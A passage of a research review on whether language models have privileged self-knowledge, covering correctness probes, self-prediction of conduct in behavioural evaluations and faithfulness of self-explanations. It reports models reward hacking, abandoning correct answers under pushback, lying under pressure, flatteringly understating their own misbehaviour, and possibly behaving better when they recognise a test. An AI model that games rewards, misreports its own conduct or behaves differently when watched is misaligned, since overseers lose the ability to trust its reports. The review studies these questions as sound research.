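| Gemma-2-9B | +.017* | +.023 | +.018* | +.034* | +.021* | +.025* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +.002 | +.032* | .000 | +.018* | −.012 | +.020* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −.005 | +.016 | −.010 | +.015* | −.007 | +.015* |
| Qwen3-32B | −.014 | .000 | −.010 | +.022* | −.006 | +.015* |

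Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the target's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect score, not that it leads by five points of AUC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a lead of .034 closes 6.8% of the gap, so the gap must be about .50. The outside probe's AUC was therefore about .50, which is chance, and the AUC of Gemma's own probe was about .53.

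By the same calculation, nearly all the targets' own probes score between about .49 and .57 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly .71 to .80 on the full sets. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the disputed scores to between .53 and .61. On this evidence, private information exists, but it only weakly predicts whether the model will be right. Most of what makes correctness predictable on the full set is common to all the models.

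On mathematics, scoring the disputed questions made no difference. On MATH, the target's own probe trailed the best outside probe by .004 to .011. On GSM1K, at the best layer, the outside probes led by .09 to .145 for the three smaller models, although the disputed sets for GSM1K contain only 142 to 216 questions.

### Does choosing disputed questions create the gap?

The remedy introduces its own bias. On a disputed question, the observer's result is by definition the opposite of the target's, so any information in the observer's activations about its own success is misleading. In the example above, the observer that copies B's results gets none of the 200 disputed questions right, and A's predictor gets 60% right. A coin toss would get 50%, so only ten points of the 60-point gap come from information about A. The other 50 arise because B's results mislead the observer.

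The handicap in the actual study was much smaller, but in some cases it may account for most of the lead. For Gemma on HotpotQA, the published figures imply an AUC of about .48 for the outside probe and just over .50 for Gemma's own, so most of the lead comes from the outside probe falling below chance. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, both probes were above chance, at about .56 and .57.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that disputed questions are harder and that this might favour a model's own probe. They reply that extra difficulty should hurt all the probes equally, but the outside probes lost more. This answers the objection about difficulty but not the one about selection, because selecting questions in a way that makes the observer's signal misleading would also hurt the outside probes more.

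The mathematical results are a better defence. The researchers chose the disputed problems by the same rule, and the models agreed about as often as on factual questions, yet no gap appeared. Selecting disputed questions is therefore not enough to produce a self-advantage, though it could enlarge one. Selection handicaps the observer only if its activations carry information about its own success that doesn't apply to the target, and perhaps none of the models has such information in mathematics. By the same reasoning, selection can inflate the factual gap only if at least some of the models have private information about themselves. The evidence that a private signal exists for facts is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

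A test could avoid the handicap by checking whether a probe given both models' activations predicts the target better than a probe given only the observer's. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty, as *Confidence Comes from Experience* does, also avoids singling out the questions on which one observer fails. With difficulty controlled this way, an estimate based on a stored record of the model's own past attempts reached an AUC of .79, compared with .74 for stated confidence. Another model's record did not provide the same information. Some facts about a model's success are therefore specific to that model but not private, because anyone who keeps the record can use it.

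### Why facts and not mathematics

The factual advantage is zero or slightly negative in the early layers, which mostly encode surface features of the text. It becomes reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then increases. On MATH the advantage stays near zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it is mostly negative.

Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign of memory retrieval. Models differ in which obscure facts they learned, and whether a model has retrieved one becomes clear only as it processes the question. On their account, solving a math problem depends on its structure, which any competent model can read from the text.

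They also tested how much of the signal comes from the things a question mentions. They reduced each question to "This text discusses" and a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the target's activations for this input. The probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, but fell to chance on GSM1K, where the things a problem mentions matter little. Much of the factual signal is therefore familiarity with the people and things in the question. The test can't show how much of this familiarity is private, because other models are also familiar with famous names.

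*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it has recalled some knowledge, not whether its answer is true. As Ashuach and colleagues describe this work, a model's activations when it retrieves a wrong fact look like those behind a correct answer. If so, a probe could detect when a model recalls nothing about an obscure actor, but not when it confuses him with another.

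A less interesting explanation for the null result in mathematics is that the probe reads the activations before the model has begun to work through the problem. The models had up to 2,048 tokens for that work, and if a model drops a minus sign along the way, its activations at the end of the question can't reflect that mistake. For factual questions, the models had at most 32 tokens to answer, so most of the relevant retrieval may be complete by the end of the question. The same difficulty with long answers limited the models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own outputs.

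Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found the same divide with probes that also read only the question, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. After training on trivia, the probes predicted success on other factual datasets but not on a mathematical one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads activations later, partway through a written solution. Once its baseline includes the difficulty of the question, the activations add little to predictions across different questions, but they still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. However, another model that read the two partial solutions might separate them equally well. Repeating Ashuach and colleagues' comparison at that stage, with every model reading the target's partial solution, would show whether models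 lack a private signal in mathematics altogether or only before they begin a solution.

### If the signal exists but the model does not report it

The researchers needed thousands of marked answers and a trained classifier to extract this signal. The model itself may never use it when asked how confident it is.

Several studies suggest that models often don't fully use their internal correctness signals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with a model's stated probabilities for its forecasts. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance came true 70% of the time, and the average error was .093 for its stated probabilities and .044 for the probe's. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUCs of .6 to .8 for probes on items where stated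 confidence is near chance, and attributes this to a failure to read out the signal, not a lack of capacity.

But a model's reports do reflect some internal evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on activations recorded just after the model answered, before it was asked to check the answer. The probe's score correlated at .91 with the model's later verdict on the answer and at .60 with its stated confidence, but only at .46 with whether the answer was correct. The verdict and confidence reflected an evaluation the model had already made, which was often wrong.

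A probe trained on correctness may pick up the model's opinion of its answer, which usually agrees with the facts. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models of up to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers were right, then examined cases where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu had built directions in the activations only from the difference between correct and incorrect answers, yet these tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones. They did so in all eight comparisons where Lu transferred them between mathematics and film trivia, with AUCs of .57 to .87. The finding may not carry over to Ashuach and colleagues' work, because they took activations from the end of the question and Lu took them from the end of the answer. Lu doesn't regard the result as evidence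 of privileged access.

For factual questions, a null result for stated confidence does not show that the model lacks private information. Moran and Whiting found that the link between confidence and performance mostly disappears when the questions on which models agree are removed, while the activation probes show a self-advantage only on the questions where models disagree. One explanation is that the signal exists but the yes-or-no answer doesn't reflect it. Training might change this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains a model to state a probe's scores as its confidence. A model trained this way would have a self-advantage only if another model, trained on the same scores, predicted its success less well.

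Xiao and colleagues' cross-training experiment comes close to this test, because each model could have learned to use any private signal in its activations. But they compared the predictors on all the questions together. Rescoring them on the questions that only Qwen or only Llama answered correctly would show whether agreement hid an advantage there too. Ashuach and colleagues' figures suggest that any advantage would be small, unless larger models or better probes reveal a stronger signal. Even a report that conveyed all of the signal they found would do little better than a coin toss on the disputed questions, and on the rest another model's prediction would do about as well.

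## Conduct in behavioural evaluations: self-descriptions that fit any model

What developers would most like to learn by asking a model is how it behaves, such as how often it lies under pressure or drops a correct answer when a user objects. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether asking works. They measured the conduct of twelve model entries in nine evaluations and compared fifteen ways of predicting it. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without a little step-by-step reasoning.

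Three evaluations use MMLU exam questions from 57 subjects to measure how often a model answers correctly, how often it gives up a correct answer, and how often it picks an option it believes to be wrong because that option earns more points (reward hacking). DiscrimEval tests yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs or parole and records whether the applicant's demographics change the answer. MASK pressures a model to assert something it does not believe. In the other four, the model acts as an agent with tools. Two, both from τ²-bench, score the same airline customer-service conversations, one for forbidden changes to bookings and the other for hand-offs to a human. PropensityBench offers a forbidden tool under rising pressure, and a set of scenarios from Anthropic gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

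### Conditions and rates

Each evaluation divides into conditions, and the model has a measured rate in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, a condition is one exam subject, such as astronomy. The model answers 20 questions on that subject, and after each correct answer the user insists that another option is right. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons.

A prediction method gives one number per condition, and its score is the correlation between those numbers and the measured rates. A method that gives the same number for every condition scores zero.

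When asked how often it would change its answer under pushback, Llama-3.3-70B said 0% for every subject. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average rate at which the other models changed their answers predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.37.

Blandfort and Pawar chose the best settings for each method on one part of the data, froze them, and scored the rest once. For sycophancy, they used 34 subjects for tuning and 23 for the test. Before scoring, they also wrote down thirteen expected outcomes. Nine held, one held partly and three failed.

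### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. Suppose a model abandons 20% of its correct answers in astronomy in the long run, and the test contains 15 of them. The measured rate will typically miss the true one by about 10 percentage points. If the true rates vary across subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points, then

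reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 15² / (15² + 10²) = 0.69

Reliability is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same rates. A perfect predictor knows the true rates without noise, so its correlation with one noisy measurement is the square root of the reliability. This noise ceiling is 0.83. If the true rates varied by only 5 points, the ceiling would be 0.45, and a weak correlation would provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

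Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations because the reliability was below 0.5 or the rate never varied. In nine of the 15, the model never misbehaved in the test conditions. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the Anthropic scenarios, so there was no variation to predict.

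### What asking adds

The table gives the average correlation for the main methods, and the median share of the noise ceiling that each reached.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 | 0% |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 | 16% |
| The model, asked about itself after seeing its record on other conditions | +0.19 | 23% |
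| Claude Sonnet 4, after seeing the same record | +0.28 | 34% |
| The model, asked about itself after seeing the exact items | +0.24 | 27% |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general after seeing the exact items | +0.28 | 36% |
| Other models' answers about themselves after seeing the exact items, averaged | +0.35 | 47% |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | 69% |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. When the exact items were shown, asking about "capable AI agents in general" did 0.03 better than asking about the model (95% interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse).

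The model's record was no more useful to the model than to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4 could be better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

The +0.35 score for other models' answers should be interpreted with some caution, because averaging many models cancels individual errors, as it does for the consensus in Moran and Whiting's study.

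The generic question is not a perfect control either. A model asked about AI agents in general might answer from its own inclinations, in which case equal scores would mean that both questions draw on self-knowledge. A model might also simulate itself because the description of the situation says "you", even if the final question does not. Blandfort and Pawar checked the effect of this wording by rewriting the descriptions in the third person, and the self and generic questions still scored within 0.01 of each other.

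A better test scores one model's answers against every model's behaviour. If a model's answers depend on its own inclinations, they should fit its own behaviour best, however the question is worded. On average, models' answers about themselves scored +0.27 against their own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour. (The +0.27 is higher than the +0.24 in the table, probably because this analysis skips constant answers instead of scoring them as zero.) In the tuning data, the advantage in fitting a model's own behaviour was large on PropensityBench (+0.21) and exam accuracy (+0.17), but in the test data it was −0.11 and +0.03.

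Models do sometimes project themselves onto others. In the tuning data on exam accuracy, a model's predictions about another named model fitted its own results (+0.28) better than those of the model it was asked about (+0.21). Reading a question apparently engages the model's own ability to answer it, and this affects its prediction no matter which model the prediction is about. Blandfort and Pawar regard this as a kind of privileged information, but not reported self-knowledge.

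### How much was there to know?

Because agreement between models can hide a self-advantage, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation is specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.80 and c is 0.90, the other models' average rates explain 79% of the measurable variation, and the remaining 21% is specific to the model. The table lists this share beside the test correlations for the evaluations where a figure is available.

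| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Asked about itself, with items | Asked about AI agents in general, with items | Other models' answers, with items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Airline hand-offs | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
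| Airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

Sycophancy and MASK fall in between. On exam accuracy, models find the same subjects hard, so a tie between the self and generic questions was almost inevitable. A tie is more informative where the model-specific share of variation is large. That share is an upper limit on what a model could report, because some of the variation may be stable but inaccessible to the model. It also depends on which models are in the pool.

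The two airline evaluations give a model the most to know about its own behaviour, but they are among the weakest tests. The self question scored 0.20 higher than the generic one in these evaluations. This apparent self-advantage is uncertain because each evaluation has only seven test conditions, and a correlation computed from seven points has a standard error of about 0.4. Averaging over eleven models reduces the error to 0.12 at best. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour as well as or better than its own answers did.

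The airline tasks, PropensityBench and the Anthropic scenarios share a further problem, which Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge. When the model predicts whether it will break the rules, it is given only the opening state of a run that may last dozens of steps, so it has to forecast the user's replies and the results of its tool calls. A wrong prediction may be due to that difficulty rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

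DiscrimEval gives the most informative null result in the study because it avoids most of these problems. It involves a single decision, has 33 test conditions and leaves plenty of model-specific variation, though five of the twelve entries were excluded because their measurements were unreliable. The self and generic questions tied at +0.26.

### The part that survives the controls

Blandfort and Pawar looked for a private signal too small to show up in the overall scores. They removed the part explained by the other models' average behaviour from both the predictions and the measured rates, then correlated what remained. The correlation was +0.04, with an interval that includes zero, when a model was asked about itself without seeing the items. It was +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) when the model could see them.

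The contribution comes from DiscrimEval (+0.15), which was among the outcomes specified in advance, and sycophancy (+0.21), which was not. Of the 87 combinations of model and evaluation, 52 were positive, compared with about 44 expected by chance.

The remaining signal need not be self-knowledge. A model may notice something in an item that the average of the other models' behaviour does not reflect, such as an unusually persuasive objection, and any other careful reader might notice it too. A further check on the tuning data supports this explanation. If asking about "you" brought out private information, the difference between a model's self answer and its generic answer should predict how its behaviour departs from the average. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, none reliably different from zero. This check would miss self-knowledge that also shaped the generic answers, but such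 self-knowledge would have to appear in the comparison of authors with other models, where the lead was only 0.02.

### The flattering bias

Models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average (95% interval 11 to 19). When models could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, they rated themselves 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive.

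Models understated their measured misbehaviour most on PropensityBench, by 42 points, with every model answering zero in every condition. On reward hacking, the self answers were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high. This was the largest gap between self and generic answers in the six evaluations, and without it the average gap would be about 11 points. Models therefore describe themselves more favourably than they describe others, but this bias only sometimes makes their answers less accurate.

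The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. When asked "would you", models often state a policy, such as "I would not", and answer exactly 0. When asked about a typical assistant, the same models estimate a frequency, for example by noting that assistants tend to give weight to a confident user. Across individual items, the answer about the model itself was exactly 0 and the answer about a typical assistant was above 0 in 27% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3%.

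A model might know how it behaves but have a policy of denying it, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around such denials. In one version, they borrowed a survey method for sensitive topics, in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in and never admits to a particular one. The estimates did not correlate with behaviour. In another, they asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. Only one model then gave informative answers on PropensityBench (about +0.47). These results make deliberate concealment a less likely explanation, but Blandfort and Pawar concede that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

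### Frontier models

The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations where both groups' behaviour varied enough, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). Blandfort and Pawar had planned to call the groups equivalent only if the data ruled out an advantage of 0.05 or more, which they did not. The interval even includes an advantage of 0.15, which would be large compared with the scores in this study, so the result leaves open whether self-reports improve with scale. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (r = +0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

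The frontier models' gains were not specific to predicting themselves. Reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions made with the items in view by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it raised accuracy on the generic question by more, 0.26 and 0.28 respectively. The frontier models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own.

The best-behaved models are the hardest to test this way, because a model that never misbehaves has no pattern of misbehaviour to predict. The zero rates of misbehaviour may not hold in ordinary use, since a model that recognises a public evaluation may behave better in it. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this.

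### The fixed-point problem

If a model does not know its tendencies, a developer could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models saw groups of yes-or-no questions and learned to state how many out of 100 similar questions they would answer "yes". They were then tested on predicting their acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer than when "no" is. On 40 question categories held out of training, all four predicted their own gap much better than before. Gemma 4 31B, for example, improved from +0.76 to +0.95, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from −0.17 to +0.72.

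But the training also changes the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Suppose a model says yes to 30% of a certain kind of question, and a developer trains it to report "30". If the training also raises its rate to 40%, the report is now wrong, although the model has learned its record perfectly. Training again on the new record could shift the rate again. What the developer needs is a fixed point, meaning a model whose behaviour stays the same when it is trained on its own record:

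M = finetune(M₀, behaviour of M)

where M₀ is the original model. There is no guarantee that repeated rounds would reach one, and Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round.

The problem was small for Gemma, whose behaviour barely changed. Qwen2.5-72B's behaviour changed more, and its predictions matched its old behaviour (+0.95) better than its new behaviour (+0.85). Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most. Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it used to be, but the figures they print show its predictions matching its new behaviour (+0.93) better than its old behaviour (+0.74). The amount of change does not fully explain how accurate the predictions were, since DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least and ended up with the least accurate predictions of itself.

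Fine-tuning can also improve a score without adding self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, it raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.41. But the other models' average also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma's behaviour more typical. Subtracting that leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma. The other three models gained only 0.07 to 0.14 on the same measure, and there was no consistent gain on exam accuracy or sycophancy. As with Naphade and colleagues' fine-tuned model, an observer trained on the same records might have made the same gain.

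### Why tendencies may be hard to report

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They offer a more specific hypothesis for why fine-tuning fails. The activations that produce an answer to one prompt represent what the model will say, so training only has to connect those activations to a report. But if a model caves 40% of the time in astronomy, no single pass through the network represents that rate, which exists only across its responses to many prompts. Fine-tuning can then only teach the model to associate a number with a type of question.

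This would explain why the gains were so narrow. It also fits another of their experiments. Training Llama-3.3-70B on single-prompt self-prediction, as Binder and colleagues did, raised its accuracy on that task from 45.8% to 73.6% but barely changed its self-reports about tendencies (+0.18 before, +0.19 after).

The hypothesis explains less about the predictions that models made with the items in view. There the model judged one item at a time and the experimenters did the averaging, so the model did not need to know a rate, yet it still predicted poorly. One possible reason is that models seldom simulate their own answers without training, as the poor scores before training in Binder and colleagues' study suggest. Blandfort and Pawar propose having the model write its answer to the item and then predict from it. They also propose training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations,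 which would show whether the information is absent or merely unreported. They present the account as an interpretation and ran neither test.

### Other studies of what models say and do

The scores so far compare one model's behaviour across situations, where general knowledge of AI assistants can help. That knowledge doesn't help when different models are compared on the same trait, because it would lead them all to describe themselves alike. Contreras (2026) made this comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, giving 25 models 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of AI systems, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and having 151 people rate samples of the models' responses. The average correlation between self-description and rating was .09, with an interval from −.07 to .18.

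Unreliable ratings cannot account for this, since by Contreras's estimate they were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. People agreed most about how guarded a model is, but the models' own descriptions of their guardedness correlated at −.14 with the ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at .40, although with only 25 models its interval includes zero. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within single models, higher self-reported scores went with lower scores in behaviour for several traits.

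*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour on 23 features, such as when an agent asks the user questions. The models had distinct habits. A profile built from a tenth of the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the remaining tasks about 80% of the time. The study also asked 14 of the models which option best described their typical behaviour on each feature. They picked their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the features, against 33.3% for random choice. Scores ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The study had no outside observer for comparison, and a model that named the most common habit of AI agents in general would probably also beat random choice.

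Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, report a more positive result. They argue that broad personality questionnaires predict specific acts poorly even in people, so they asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at +0.40 across three tasks, while a personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the relationship disappeared for sycophancy and held only for some other behaviours. A model that can see its earlier statement may act on it, and anyone who read the conversation could make the same prediction. A developer who asks a model about its future conduct is in a position closer to the separate conversations.

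A model's self-descriptions and its behaviour may also depend on different internal states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes experiments that steer open models by adding patterns to their activations. Patterns derived from descriptions of a cautious or daring character changed the models' self-reports more than a control did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed their risk-taking in none. Patterns derived from the models' own choices changed their risk-taking but had only weak and inconsistent effects on their self-reports.

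## Explaining one's own answers: a null result beside positive ones

Developers also ask models why they gave a particular answer. The explanation usually implies a prediction. For example, if a model says that it gave an answer because of a hint in the prompt, removing the hint should change the answer. The question here is whether a model can predict better than an outside observer which edits would have changed its answer.

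In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*. Three other studies report one, or something close to one, and the earliest used the same two models.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In most earlier work, experimenters planted hints in prompts, so they knew in advance what might have swayed the model. Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and drew 30 replies to each. An investigating agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how much each edit changed the behaviour's frequency.

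In one case, an animation script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the error. Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time when the rest of the script was deleted.

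The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are not obviously false, because the agent had thought each edit worth testing.

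Karvonen and colleagues tested self-access in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. The trained model read a conversation with the target model, including the target's reply, then the claim, and answered yes or no. On 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama, the self-trained model did no better than the cross-trained one.

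All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without training on the target. The text therefore contains evidence about the effect of an edit that a strong reader can use without special knowledge of the model. But the test could have missed a small self-advantage. If both predictors were right on about 75% of the claims, the margin of error on the difference between them would be around three points.

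Another experiment in the same study suggests there may be little private information to find. The researchers gave Opus three tools that translate Gemma's activations into words or lists of active concepts. Opus had an AUC of .814 from the conversation alone and between .808 and .812 with a tool. One tool's free-form descriptions of activations explicitly linked the edited detail to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. The activations may not contain the causal relationship, or the tools may fail to extract it.

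### Explaining features, interventions and hints

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. The target stayed fixed, and the model trained to explain it was either a copy of the target or a different model. "Self-explanation" here therefore means explanation by a fine-tuned copy.

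The questions about features concern what a direction in the target's activations stands for. If a direction becomes active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the direction into the explaining model's input in place of a word and asked the model what it meant. Another model graded the descriptions against existing labels. Whole activations taken from ordinary text have no labels, so their score measures how well the description predicts where the activation pattern appears. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and both scores run up to 100.

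| Explaining model | Similarity of its activations to the target's | Feature descriptions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The 70B model's row is for a version with a translation layer that the researchers had already fitted to the target's activations. When that layer started from random numbers instead, the otherwise identical model's scores fell to 63.9 and 12.6.

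Size did not make up for a mismatch in activations, which is evidence against general ability as the explanation. But the target's closest relatives described its features as well as the target did. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-trained version of the model even beat the target, by 57.1 to 43.5. This part of the study therefore shows no self-advantage by the criterion Song and colleagues applied to grammar, which requires a boost beyond what similarity predicts. A model can apparently interpret activations that represent information the way its own do, and its siblings' activations do so in nearly the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise reports that tools for reading a model's activations usually work better when researchers build them from that model. The explaining model also receives the activation as an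 input, so it need not observe its own processing.

The other two kinds of question concern interventions. In activation patching, the researchers replace some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model predicts whether the output changes and what it becomes. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice exam question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explaining model predicts what the target would answer without the hint. For this task, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, as Karvonen and colleagues later did.

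| Question | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, exact answer | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Patching, exact answer | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Hint removal, exact answer | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Hint removal, exact answer | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Hint removal, change or no change | Qwen | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Hint removal, change or no change | Llama | 74.2 | 71.3 |

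The exact answer includes both whether the output changes and what it becomes. The last two rows give an F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms.

Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so the pattern can't come from one model being a generally stronger explainer or an easier target. But the patching result may not depend much on reading activations. When the researchers withheld the replaced activation, Qwen still scored 59.9 on itself, more than Llama scored with the activation. Llama scored 45.2 on itself without the activation, also ahead of Qwen. At least half of each lead therefore comes from something other than reading the activation, perhaps from the model's ability to work out what it would answer.

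### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did no training. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make decisions and explain them. One task describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and has to guess what the first would say about a similar patient, with up to two details changed. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

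normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B on three of the datasets, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 73.2% to 80.5%, which is about 27% of the possible 26.8-point improvement. Across all seven datasets, the 18 models' scores on this measure ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested for a self-advantage by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse with these replacements.

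| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Predictors without an explanation were wrong about 30% of the time, so the self-advantage is roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred.

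The comparison also gives the outside model little to work with, because it was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and was told nothing else about the target. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet mentioned her low salary, junior post, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer tenure, the two models' answers diverged. All five predictors were right when given a model's own explanation and wrong when given the other's. Sonnet's explanation may have described Sonnet accurately, even though it was wrong for GPT-5.2.

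Self-explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led every predictor to the wrong guess. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

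Training a model to explain itself runs into the fixed-point problem that Blandfort and Pawar described. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens to a model's explanations when its behaviour drifts. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with and without a hint, wrote out the correct explanations ("would change to B", for instance) and trained the model on them. A second term in the training objective penalised departures from the original behaviour:

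loss = error on explanations + λ × change in behaviour

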